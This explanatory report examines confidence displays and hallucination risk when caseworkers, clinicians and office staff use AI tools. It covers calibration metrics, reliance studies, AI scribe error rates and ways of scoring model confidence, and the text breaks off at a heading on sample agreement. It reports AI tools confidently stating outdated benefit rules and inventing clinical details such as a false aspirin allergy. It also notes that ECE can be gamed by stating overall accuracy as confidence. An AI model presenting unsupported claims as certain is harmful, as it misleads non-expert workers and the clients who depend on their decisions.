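# Calibrated uncertainty display and hallucination risk in AI assistants for non-expert workers

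## What a confidence signal is and how its accuracy is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions and draft text for benefits caseworkers, community health workers, advisers and office staff, who decide what to do with the result. The models write just as fluently when they are wrong. One proposed remedy is a confidence signal, which is anything the user sees that indicates how likely an answer is to be right, such as a percentage, label, colour, hedging phrase or refusal.

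Suppose a caseworker is helping a client apply for SNAP, the US food benefit programme formerly called food stamps. The client is 58, has no children and is out of work. SNAP limits how long adults without dependents can receive benefits without working enough hours, so the caseworker asks a chatbot whether the limit applies. It replies in two clear sentences that the limit covers ages 18 to 54, so the client is exempt. That was correct until 4 July 2025, but the upper age is now 64, according to the Food and Nutrition Service's memo to state agencies, *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025). Nothing in the chatbot's wording shows the error. A wrong answer about a 61-year-old client could even cite a real exemption, because people aged 60 and over remain exempt from a separate set of work requirements.

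The scene is invented but plausible. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test built from 459 SNAP scenarios, the best model in October 2026 scored 77%. Models consistently struggled when the answer depended on state or local office procedure, and they scored lower on some recent rule changes, such as those for immigrants. They did better on questions about exceptions to the work rules than on most others, so a current model may well answer correctly for this client. The caseworker cannot be expected to know every rule herself, because nonprofit caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). That paper, *LLMs in social services*, reports an experiment in which wrong chatbot suggestions sharply lowered caseworkers' accuracy.

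### Why the person's last word may not protect the client

The chatbot's reply is a hallucination, meaning a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the word came to cover both cases. It came into use in machine translation, for output unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, true or not. Once models were answering questions from memory, it came to cover factual errors as well.

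Liu and colleagues join the two senses by asking which "world" counts as the truth when checking a statement, and which source wins when sources conflict. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. That reply is a hallucination relative to the passage but correct about the real world. The caseworker can face the reverse when a tool faithfully quotes a SNAP manual from early 2025. The answer is not a hallucination relative to the manual, but it is wrong about the law.

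Her chatbot is an assistive tool, which some papers call "low-autonomy". It suggests or drafts, while a person decides and acts. She is a non-expert worker, meaning someone who does a job with AI help and cannot reliably check the answer from their own knowledge, even if they have training in other parts of the job.

The caseworker's final decision is a safeguard only if she can tell when an answer is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates the power to stop or change an output from the ability to detect the cues that something is wrong with it. The caseworker has all of that power, but if she can't detect the cues, she passes on wrong answers just as she does right ones, and the client finds out when the benefits stop.

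*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), a small study, shows how badly human checking can fail. Ten marketing and sales professionals read eight AI-written analyses of sales data, explained in plain language, and listed the flaws they found. The conditions encouraged careful checking. Each task carried a highlighted note that the AI often makes mistakes, participants had to restate the method in their own words, and the top three earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 pay. They still caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the serious ones. In one task, the AI had to estimate sales for prices between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. In a second survey, with 18 people, eight of nine noticed this flaw when the analysis was laid out in clear steps, but only four of nine did when each step also included alternative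 methods. The samples are tiny and the company was hypothetical, but the participants worked in the field and many of the flaws took no technical knowledge to see.

In a representative US survey of 1,503 people from May 2025, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), 70% thought that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time. Respondents also disliked general warnings. This is understandable because a warning that applies to every answer doesn't help people choose which ones to check, and a caseworker with a full waiting room cannot check them all.

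### Calibration and discrimination, worked by hand

Whether a confidence signal can help with that choice depends on its calibration and its discrimination. A signal is calibrated when confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that an evaluator can measure either with only a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. It can also come from a probability or phrase the model writes about its own answer, which papers call verbalized confidence, or an evaluator can infer it from behaviour such as hedging and refusing. The same model can be well calibrated on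 one of these measures and badly calibrated on another. The worker normally sees only the text, so well-calibrated word probabilities don't help her unless the tool displays them.

Now let the caseworker's chatbot answer ten questions and attach a percentage to each.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size:

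$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.8-0.9| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.4-0.6| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15$$

ECE does not show whether confidence is too high or too low. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Here the gap is 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15, and the plus sign means overconfidence.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. Four right answers at 90% each miss by 0.1, the wrong one misses by 0.9, and so on:

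$$\text{Brier} = \frac{4(0.1)^2 + 1(0.9)^2 + 2(0.4)^2 + 3(0.6)^2}{10} = \frac{2.25}{10} = 0.225$$

The single confident error contributes 0.81 of that 2.25, over a third of the total.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The bet wins in 12 pairs, where the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one has 60%. Ten pairs are ties, which count as five wins, and in the other two the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The AUROC is therefore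 17/24, or about 0.71. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to chance, and 1 is perfect.

A second chatbot gives 60% every time and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the caseworker choose which answers to check. If she has time to look up five of the ten, she can use the first chatbot's scores to choose the 60% group, which contains three of the four errors. With the second chatbot, she has to pick at random and finds two errors on average.

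| Chatbot | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 90% or 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Gives 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| First chatbot, figures corrected to 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

As the last row shows, recalibrating the percentages lowers ECE and improves the Brier score but does not change AUROC, because the answers keep the same order of confidence. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) notes, which is why the first chatbot scores better on it than the second despite worse calibration.

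Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment because it ignores whether the stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. But AUROC seems more useful for a worker deciding which answers to spend ten minutes checking, because it measures how well the confidence scores rank answers. The numbers themselves matter when she is deciding whether a particular answer is safe to pass on unchecked. If an answer marked "90%" has an 80% chance of being right, the risk of error is twice what the display implies.

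Each measure has limitations. ECE is easy to game, because a model can score zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If a model is right 80% of the time both when it states 90% confidence and when it states 70%, its ECE is 0.10 with two groups and zero with one. The Brier score needs no groups and is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer whose true chance of being right is *q*, a stated probability *p* earns an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, at *p* = *q*. However, the second term depends only on how hard it is to predict whether the answer is right, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. For example, random guessing on four-option questions,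 with 25% confidence in every guess, scores 0.1875, better than any chatbot in the table. Ten answers are also far too few to judge a model reliably. A perfectly calibrated model would get at least one of five 90% answers wrong about 41% of the time.

A single percentage also doesn't show why the assistant is uncertain. The question may leave out a needed detail, such as the client's age, in which case the caseworker would ask the client. Or the model may lack the knowledge, for example because the rule changed after its training, and the caseworker would check the manual.

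Buyers of these tools will rarely find these figures in the model's documentation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports includes calibration results, though all nine include results on dozens of benchmarks. OpenAI had included calibration results in its GPT-4 report years earlier.

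### Accepting and rejecting

A good confidence signal must also change what people do. Researchers distinguish trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, behaviour they can observe case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject and adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

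| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance, if the user's own answer is wrong |
| **AI answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that counting how often people agree with the AI combines those who followed its advice with those who already had the same answer. Agreement counts are therefore not enough to fill in this table. In careful experiments, researchers record each person's answer before and after the advice, then look at the cases where the first answer differed from the AI's.

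Most people worry most about overreliance, but it is also the easiest error to reduce without improving decisions. In the earlier example of ten answers, six were right and four were wrong, so a caseworker who accepts them all makes six correct calls. If an alarming warning leads her to reject half the answers indiscriminately, she rejects two wrong answers and three right ones on average. Her overreliance has halved, but she now makes only five correct calls. If she had instead rejected the five answers at 60%, she would have made seven.

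Signal detection theory, a tool from the psychology of perception, keeps these two effects apart, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI-assisted work. Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that a person rejects, *FA* the share of right answers that she rejects, and *z* the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

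Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well a person can tell errors from correct answers. The criterion, *c*, measures how readily they reject answers in general, with lower values meaning they reject more readily. The alarmed caseworker rejects half of the errors and half of the correct answers, so her *d′* is zero. Rejecting the 60% group instead would give her a *d′* of about 1.1.

The same pattern appears with real people. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 online participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and answered again. Some saw the words to which the model had assigned low probability highlighted in red or pink. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, highlighting raised the share who rejected wrong advice from 0.44 to 0.62. The share who accepted right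 advice fell from 0.66 to 0.52, but this drop was not statistically significant, and neither was the change in the study's measure of appropriate reliance. In signal detection terms, *d′* rose only from 0.26 to 0.36 while *c* fell from 0.28 to −0.13, which means that people mostly became readier to reject advice. A plain reminder to verify the answer did improve appropriate reliance on these questions (p = 0.04, with no correction for multiple tests), but not on a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar.

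Wariness can still be the right policy when errors are serious. Under the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a person should reject an answer if the rate at which its cue appears among wrong answers, divided by the rate among right ones, exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the odds that an answer is right, multiplied by how much rejecting a right answer matters relative to accepting a wrong one. With six right answers, four wrong ones and equal stakes, it is 1.5. The 60% mark appears on three of the four wrong answers and two of the six right ones, a ratio of 2.25, so she should reject those answers. The 90% mark has a ratio of 0.375, so she should accept those. If accepting a wrong answer matters three times as much, the threshold falls to 0.5 and neither decision changes. The chatbot that always gives 60% doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones,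 so its ratio is 1, and she should accept everything at the lower stakes and reject everything at the higher.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows that people can act on a confidence signal without making better decisions if the signal is inaccurate. Its 210 participants watched recorded sessions of a person directing an AI in a puzzle and judged whether the AI had placed the intended piece. With the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones. The researchers then made the messages describe each piece precisely and used the correct answers to add hedges to wrong placements. Participants then accepted only 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of right ones. But when the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, with an AUROC of about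 0.55, barely better than chance, participants deferred to the hedges and decided no better.

Any confidence signal raises three questions: whether it is accurate, whether people understand it, and whether they act better because of it. Researchers can measure accuracy with just a model and an answer key. To measure understanding, they have to ask people how likely they think an answer is to be right. To find out whether people act better, they need a record of people's decisions, preferably from people doing their own jobs. Records from people doing their own jobs are scarce. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

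## Office assistants and AI note-takers that show no confidence signal

Many office AI tools show no confidence signal for individual answers or sentences. They draft a summary, an email or a case note and add a line of small print saying that AI can make mistakes. Because this warning is the same on every draft, it is no more useful for choosing what to check than the chatbot that gave 60% every time. It may make people more careful in general, but someone with a two-page meeting summary must still check all of it or guess where the mistakes are.

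### Microsoft 365 Copilot at the Department for Work and Pensions

In a trial from October 2024 to March 2025, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which administers benefits and state pensions, gave 3,549 staff the paid version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, where it drafts, summarises and searches. The staff all worked in central office roles such as policy, finance and digital. Frontline staff in Jobcentres got no access, so the trial doesn't cover casework with claimants.

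*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (DWP, 2026) surveyed all licence holders, of whom 1,716 replied, and 2,535 colleagues without licences in similar grades and business areas. It also drew on interviews of about an hour each with 19 users. About 90% of users said that Copilot saved them time, and 85% rated the accuracy of its meeting notes as good or very good. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, DWP estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day.

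In the interviews, users described irrelevant content, wrong emphasis, overly general summaries and the occasional nonsense sentence. Several had noticed that vague prompts could lead to hallucinations. They considered these problems manageable and said they consistently reviewed and edited drafts because they felt responsible for the final product. They were most confident when Copilot drew on internal or familiar material, because they could compare the draft with what they already knew. They were warier of web sources and unfamiliar subjects, which non-expert workers face much of the time.

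For a few users, checking cancelled the benefit. One had to review Copilot's output to see whether it was relevant, and felt that doing the job by hand would have been better. But someone who used it for meeting minutes barely had to change them and could participate more in the meeting.

The trial could not establish how accurate the output was, because DWP relied on what staff reported. No one compared the meeting notes with recordings or counted the errors that staff caught and missed. A user who overlooks an invented action point will rate the notes as accurate, so the 85% figure partly reflects how many errors people noticed. The finding on work quality has the same problem, because the 0.49-point rise was on a seven-point scale of people's satisfaction with their own work.

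The estimated time saving is also uncertain. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and these users were much keener on AI than the comparison group. Adjusting for that difference raised DWP's estimate from 10 to 12 minutes to 19. The adjustment relied on asking people after months of use how interested they had been at the start, and DWP acknowledges that their experience may have influenced their answers. The 19 minutes is an average over eight tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for searching, so it is unclear how much time the tool saves in a whole working day.

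Other surveys suggest that workers check AI output less consistently than the DWP interviews imply. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, though this could include people who usually check. People may also miss errors without knowing it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 14% were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

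### AI notes in social work and clinics

Meeting minutes usually go to people who attended, but a social worker's note enters the official record of someone who may never read it, and colleagues may base decisions on the note months later.

By early 2026, 85 UK local authorities were using AI transcription in social care, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research cited in the charity CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 authorities in England and Scotland during 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026). Almost all the social workers said the tools brought meaningful benefits (Government Technology, *AI transcription in social work saving time*). They also accepted full responsibility for the output. But they differed widely on how reliable it was and on what keeping a "human in the loop" meant, according to the extract in the Probation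 Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*.

Government Technology reports that councils' own evaluations focused on efficiency rather than outcomes for people receiving care. CARE mentions reports of false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. These errors are serious, but interviews and individual cases cannot show how common they are. Better error counts come from medicine, where an "ambient scribe" listens to a consultation and drafts the note for a clinician to edit and sign.

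*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, and found that about 1% of transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. It classified 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because they added violence or false associations. Note-taking tools also use a language model to turn the conversation into a note, and newer studies count errors in the note itself.

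For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis assessed 356 drafts of their own notes, written by an AI scribe they used in July and August 2024. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and errors that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected in 5.3%. One such error was an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain that was not part of the plan. The doctors had volunteered for the pilot and knew the cases, so other reviewers might find fewer errors.

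Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some were recordings of real British clinicians with actors as patients, others were US encounters, and the researchers wrote the rest. AI models searched the resulting 565 notes for errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each important candidate error, and a third model decided ties. By this standard, 31.3% of notes contained at least one error. Leaving out invented identities and dates, which a linked patient record might have supplied, lowered the figure to 24.8%.

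The errors show how rarely these products signal uncertainty. Two products described physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. In one recording, the patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold a needed drug. In the last two cases, the tool could have left a gap marked "inaudible". Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products flagged something as unknown.

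The table also includes the largest sentence-by-sentence count, by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which 50 doctors annotated 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. Fox and colleagues, who summarise the study, point out that it has ties to a vendor.

| Study | Who judged | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Doctors, on their own drafts | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |
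| Asgari and colleagues | 50 doctors | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models, with clinicians checking samples | 29.3% of errors, counting all additions | 15.4% of notes |

Hallucination rates look much smaller per sentence than per note. If each sentence had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would make the true share of affected notes lower.

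The standard of review matters even more. When Fox and colleagues replaced one checking model's strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of candidate errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Clinicians who reviewed samples upheld 32 of the 33 errors that the panel had accepted, but they also upheld all 13 candidates it had rejected. The researchers acknowledge that nearly all the flags may have been right, or that clinicians may tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check. A buyer comparing scribes should therefore ask how errors were counted as well as what the error rate is.

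Human-written notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same encounters. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Some of these discrepancies may be details the clinicians sensibly left out. Still, a fair trial of an AI scribe would compare the reviewed AI note with the note the worker would have written alone.

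### Why an omission cannot be highlighted

Some experimental tools colour the words with the lowest confidence scores. This can draw attention to an invented allergy, but not to one the note omits, because there are no words to colour. The omitted fact may be the most important one, even if every sentence in the note is accurate.

Automated checkers struggle for a related reason. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested AI "judges", models that read a transcript and a note and look for problems. They gave the judges pairs of notes that differed by one error. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance is 50%. Rewording the prompt or asking eight times did not make the judges usable on single notes.

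Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. A tool could list the missing facts beside the note as a kind of confidence signal, though even the second version would leave most omissions unmarked. Fox works at Composo, which has its own automated checker and therefore an interest in this problem, but the team released its test notes and prompts.

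A transcript can't include what nobody said aloud. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) distinguishes facts that a scribe left out from facts that were never in the recording, such as what a therapist learned by watching and handling the patient. Similarly, if a social worker on a home visit sees an empty fridge but doesn't mention it, she can catch the omission only from memory.

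AI scribes can also repeat an interpreter's errors. In the simulated visits of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into its notes and another carried 12. A note can therefore match the interpreter's English but misreport what the patient said, and a clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language is unlikely to notice.

In the one direct comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, and a similar share of the planted factual errors. This doesn't support the plausible suggestion in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* that people, too, may miss absent facts more often than wrong ones. Checking a visit note is a different task, but such low detection rates for both kinds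 of error are still concerning.

Delay probably makes this worse. To spot an omission, the reader must remember the conversation well enough to notice what is missing. Writing the note oneself helps, because people remember what they produce much better than what they only read. That finding comes from a meta-analysis of 86 studies cited by Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), which the Kansas Press Association republished. With an AI draft, the person only reads the note. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the median gap between visit and assessment was 3.9 hours, and for a quarter of the notes it was more than 21 hours. A full recording would settle many disputes about what someone said, but replaying an hour's visit takes an hour.

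How much a person edits is a poor guide to how carefully they checked. The Davis doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes completely unedited, while 68% of the notes they assessed had no reported problem. They must therefore have edited many notes with no reported problem, perhaps for style. On average, one doctor changed 1.9% of the AI's words and another changed 69.3%.

### The verification burden

Feigh's article, first published in *The Conversation* in November 2026, uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental effort of checking AI output. The worker has to look for errors without knowing whether there are any, what they would look like or where they would be. Someone checking an email also has no clear point at which to stop, whereas someone writing one usually knows when it is finished.

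Feigh gives several reasons why people check less than they should. Airport screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones, and a worker whose tool is usually right faces a similar problem. At the rate in the Davis study, a doctor would read about 19 notes for each one with a potentially serious error. Most of that reading has no visible result, so it can feel unproductive, and vigilance fades. A worker who does find an error must correct it and check again, and in research on AI suggestions, people were less likely to fix a mistake when the fix took more effort.

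Feigh writes that the research does not establish a universal verification "tax", and she cites productivity gains in office work. Wilkins (2026) went further than Feigh in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, an article in the online magazine *Futurism*, and concluded that AI is more trouble than it is worth.

There is good evidence that AI tools can save time. In Noy and Zhang's experiment on professional writing, people with AI finished 40% faster and produced better work. But a randomised trial published by the research group METR in 2025 found that AI increased experienced software developers' completion time by 19%, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial used early-2025 tools, so the slowdown may not hold for current ones, but the developers' mistaken belief is a reason for caution about DWP's self-reported savings. Neither experiment covered work in which a caseworker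 has to answer for a client's benefits.

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, an independent researcher's study of document work in finance, offers an explanation for the mixed results. Where checking is much cheaper than producing the work, a tool pays even if someone checks everything. Where checking costs nearly as much as doing the task, it does not. In symbols, a tool saves time when

$$P + rC + eF < W$$

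Here *P* is the time to prompt the tool and read its draft, *C* the time to check an item properly, *r* the share of items checked, *e* the share needing correction, *F* the time per correction and *W* the time to do the job unaided.

Suppose a case note takes 15 minutes to write. With an AI note-taker, the worker spends one minute getting and reading a draft, five minutes checking it and, in 31% of cases, three minutes correcting it. The average is just under seven minutes, so the tool saves time even with full checking. Now suppose the worker needs a benefit rule that takes ten minutes to look up. A chatbot answers in one minute, but checking the answer means looking up the rule anyway, so the total is 11 minutes. These figures are invented, but they show why a worker could rightly value an AI note-taker and get nothing from a chatbot whose answers she has to check every time.

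A useful confidence signal would lower *r*. Ahuja tested four models on six kinds of document task and calculated how much of the output a reviewer would need to inspect to leave no more than 1% of items wrong. His estimate was 100% for tools that stated no confidence and 49% for tools that had to cite sources and state their confidence. With the latter, the error limit held in 17 of 20 test configurations. For the benefit rule, checking 49% of answers would cut the average time from 11 minutes to about six.

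The comparison probably overstates the benefit, and it involved no human reviewers. The 100% follows from Ahuja's rule that no item can be skipped without a confidence signal, which he applied even to a task on which the plain tools made no errors. The plain tools got 3.8% of items wrong on average, so checking a random 74% would have cut the errors to 1%, assuming the reviewer caught every error in the items she checked. The confidence statements were also weak, with an average AUROC of 0.63 and only 0.52, close to chance, on summaries of real financial filings.

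Benefits questions would need a more accurate confidence signal. The best model on Vals AI's SNAP test got 23 of every 100 answers wrong. If a caseworker checked only half of the answers, the signal would have to put 22 of those 23 errors in that half to leave just one answer in 100 wrong.

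## Four ways to get a confidence score from a language model

To build a tool that flags answers for a caseworker to check, developers need a confidence score for each answer. They can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, ask the model to state it, compare several of the model's answers to the same question, or train a separate program to estimate it.

Suppose a client's aunt gives her $200, and the caseworker asks a chatbot whether the client must report the money as income for food benefits. The right answer can depend on how regular the gifts are and on the state's reporting rules. The chatbot replies that she must report it. The scores for this question are invented, but the test results are real.

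### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. If the caseworker asks for a yes or no and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8, that number can serve as the confidence score.

Longer answers take some arithmetic. Suppose the reply is "Report it as income", and its four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The probability of the whole reply is their product, 0.34. Software usually works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

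$$\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8 + \ln 0.95 = -1.07$$

Each additional token almost always lowers this total, so long answers look less certain than short ones. Developers often correct for this by averaging over the tokens, which here gives exp(−1.07/4), or 0.76. This correction has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it, according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024).

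The first token lowered the score most. Suppose the main alternative for that token was "Declare", with a probability of 0.4. The client would have received the same advice either way, so the low score would reflect a choice of wording rather than doubt about the rule. High scores can mislead too. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, the probabilities behind the AI's moves averaged 0.97, but only 53% of the moves were right.

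Early results were more encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, found that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. The score was the probability of the token "True", known as P(True). This largely avoids the wording problem, because the score depends on only one token.

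Chatbots have since gone through more training on people's ratings of their answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, showed that such training generally worsened the calibration of one Llama model's probabilities. P(True) has not held up well either. On gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.56 in tests by Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*

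Token probabilities take no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. But Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pinocchio* that the companies behind commercial models increasingly hide them. The maker of a caseworker's tool may therefore not be able to get them.

### Stated confidence

Asking the model to write down a probability works with any chatbot and adds only a few words to the reply. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) taught the language model GPT-3 to do this with arithmetic examples, such as answering 877 + 47 with 924 and a confidence of 59%. When the model used labels instead of numbers, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest", so the labels' everyday meanings gave no advantage.

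Tian and colleagues showed that later chatbots could state useful probabilities without this training. They also tried asking for several guesses, because psychologists had found that considering alternatives reduces people's overconfidence. On science exam questions, the ECE of ChatGPT's stated confidence fell from 0.23 with one guess to 0.07 with four guesses and a probability for each. Their measure of how well confidence ranked the answers hardly changed. In the example of the aunt's gift, a chatbot that gave a single answer 95% might, when asked for four guesses, give 70% to reporting the gift, 20% to not reporting it and 10% to the other two guesses together.

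By default, models often give high confidence scores whether they are right or wrong. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to maths questions from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the replies gave a confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers also clustered at the top of the scale. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested a small Gemma model that gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57.2% of the questions right. If almost every reply is marked 95%, the scores help the caseworker no more than those from the chatbot that always gave 60%. Larger commercial models can do better, and training can make a model's scores more varied.

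Researchers have also begun to trace where the stated number comes from. The model could work out a rating only when the prompt asks for one, or it could form one while processing the answer and store it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on the open model Gemma 3 27B. They focused on the model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer. A model processes text from left to right, so this activity cannot depend on a later request for a rating.

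When the researchers copied this activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. They also hid parts of the text from the model as it wrote its rating. Hiding the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than hiding an irrelevant token did, whereas hiding the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored rating, though the researchers think other processes contribute too.

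The stored rating is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Activity at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities explained 10%. Stated confidence was still slightly less accurate than average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports less favourable results from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training). One pattern of internal activity predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly, and another predicted the confidence it would state. The two patterns were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. In a related comparison, the similarity was +0.26 when the model rated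 its chances without answering, but −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in one reply. Miao and Ungar then adjusted the model's activity until its stated confidence matched the accuracy predicted by the first pattern, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

These findings are compatible, because a model can form and store a real assessment of its answer that is still a poor guide to accuracy. Asking for the rating in a separate step does not always improve calibration. Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT was better calibrated on trivia when it gave an answer and a rating together (ECE of 0.07) than when it gave the rating in a second turn (0.13).

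### Agreement between samples

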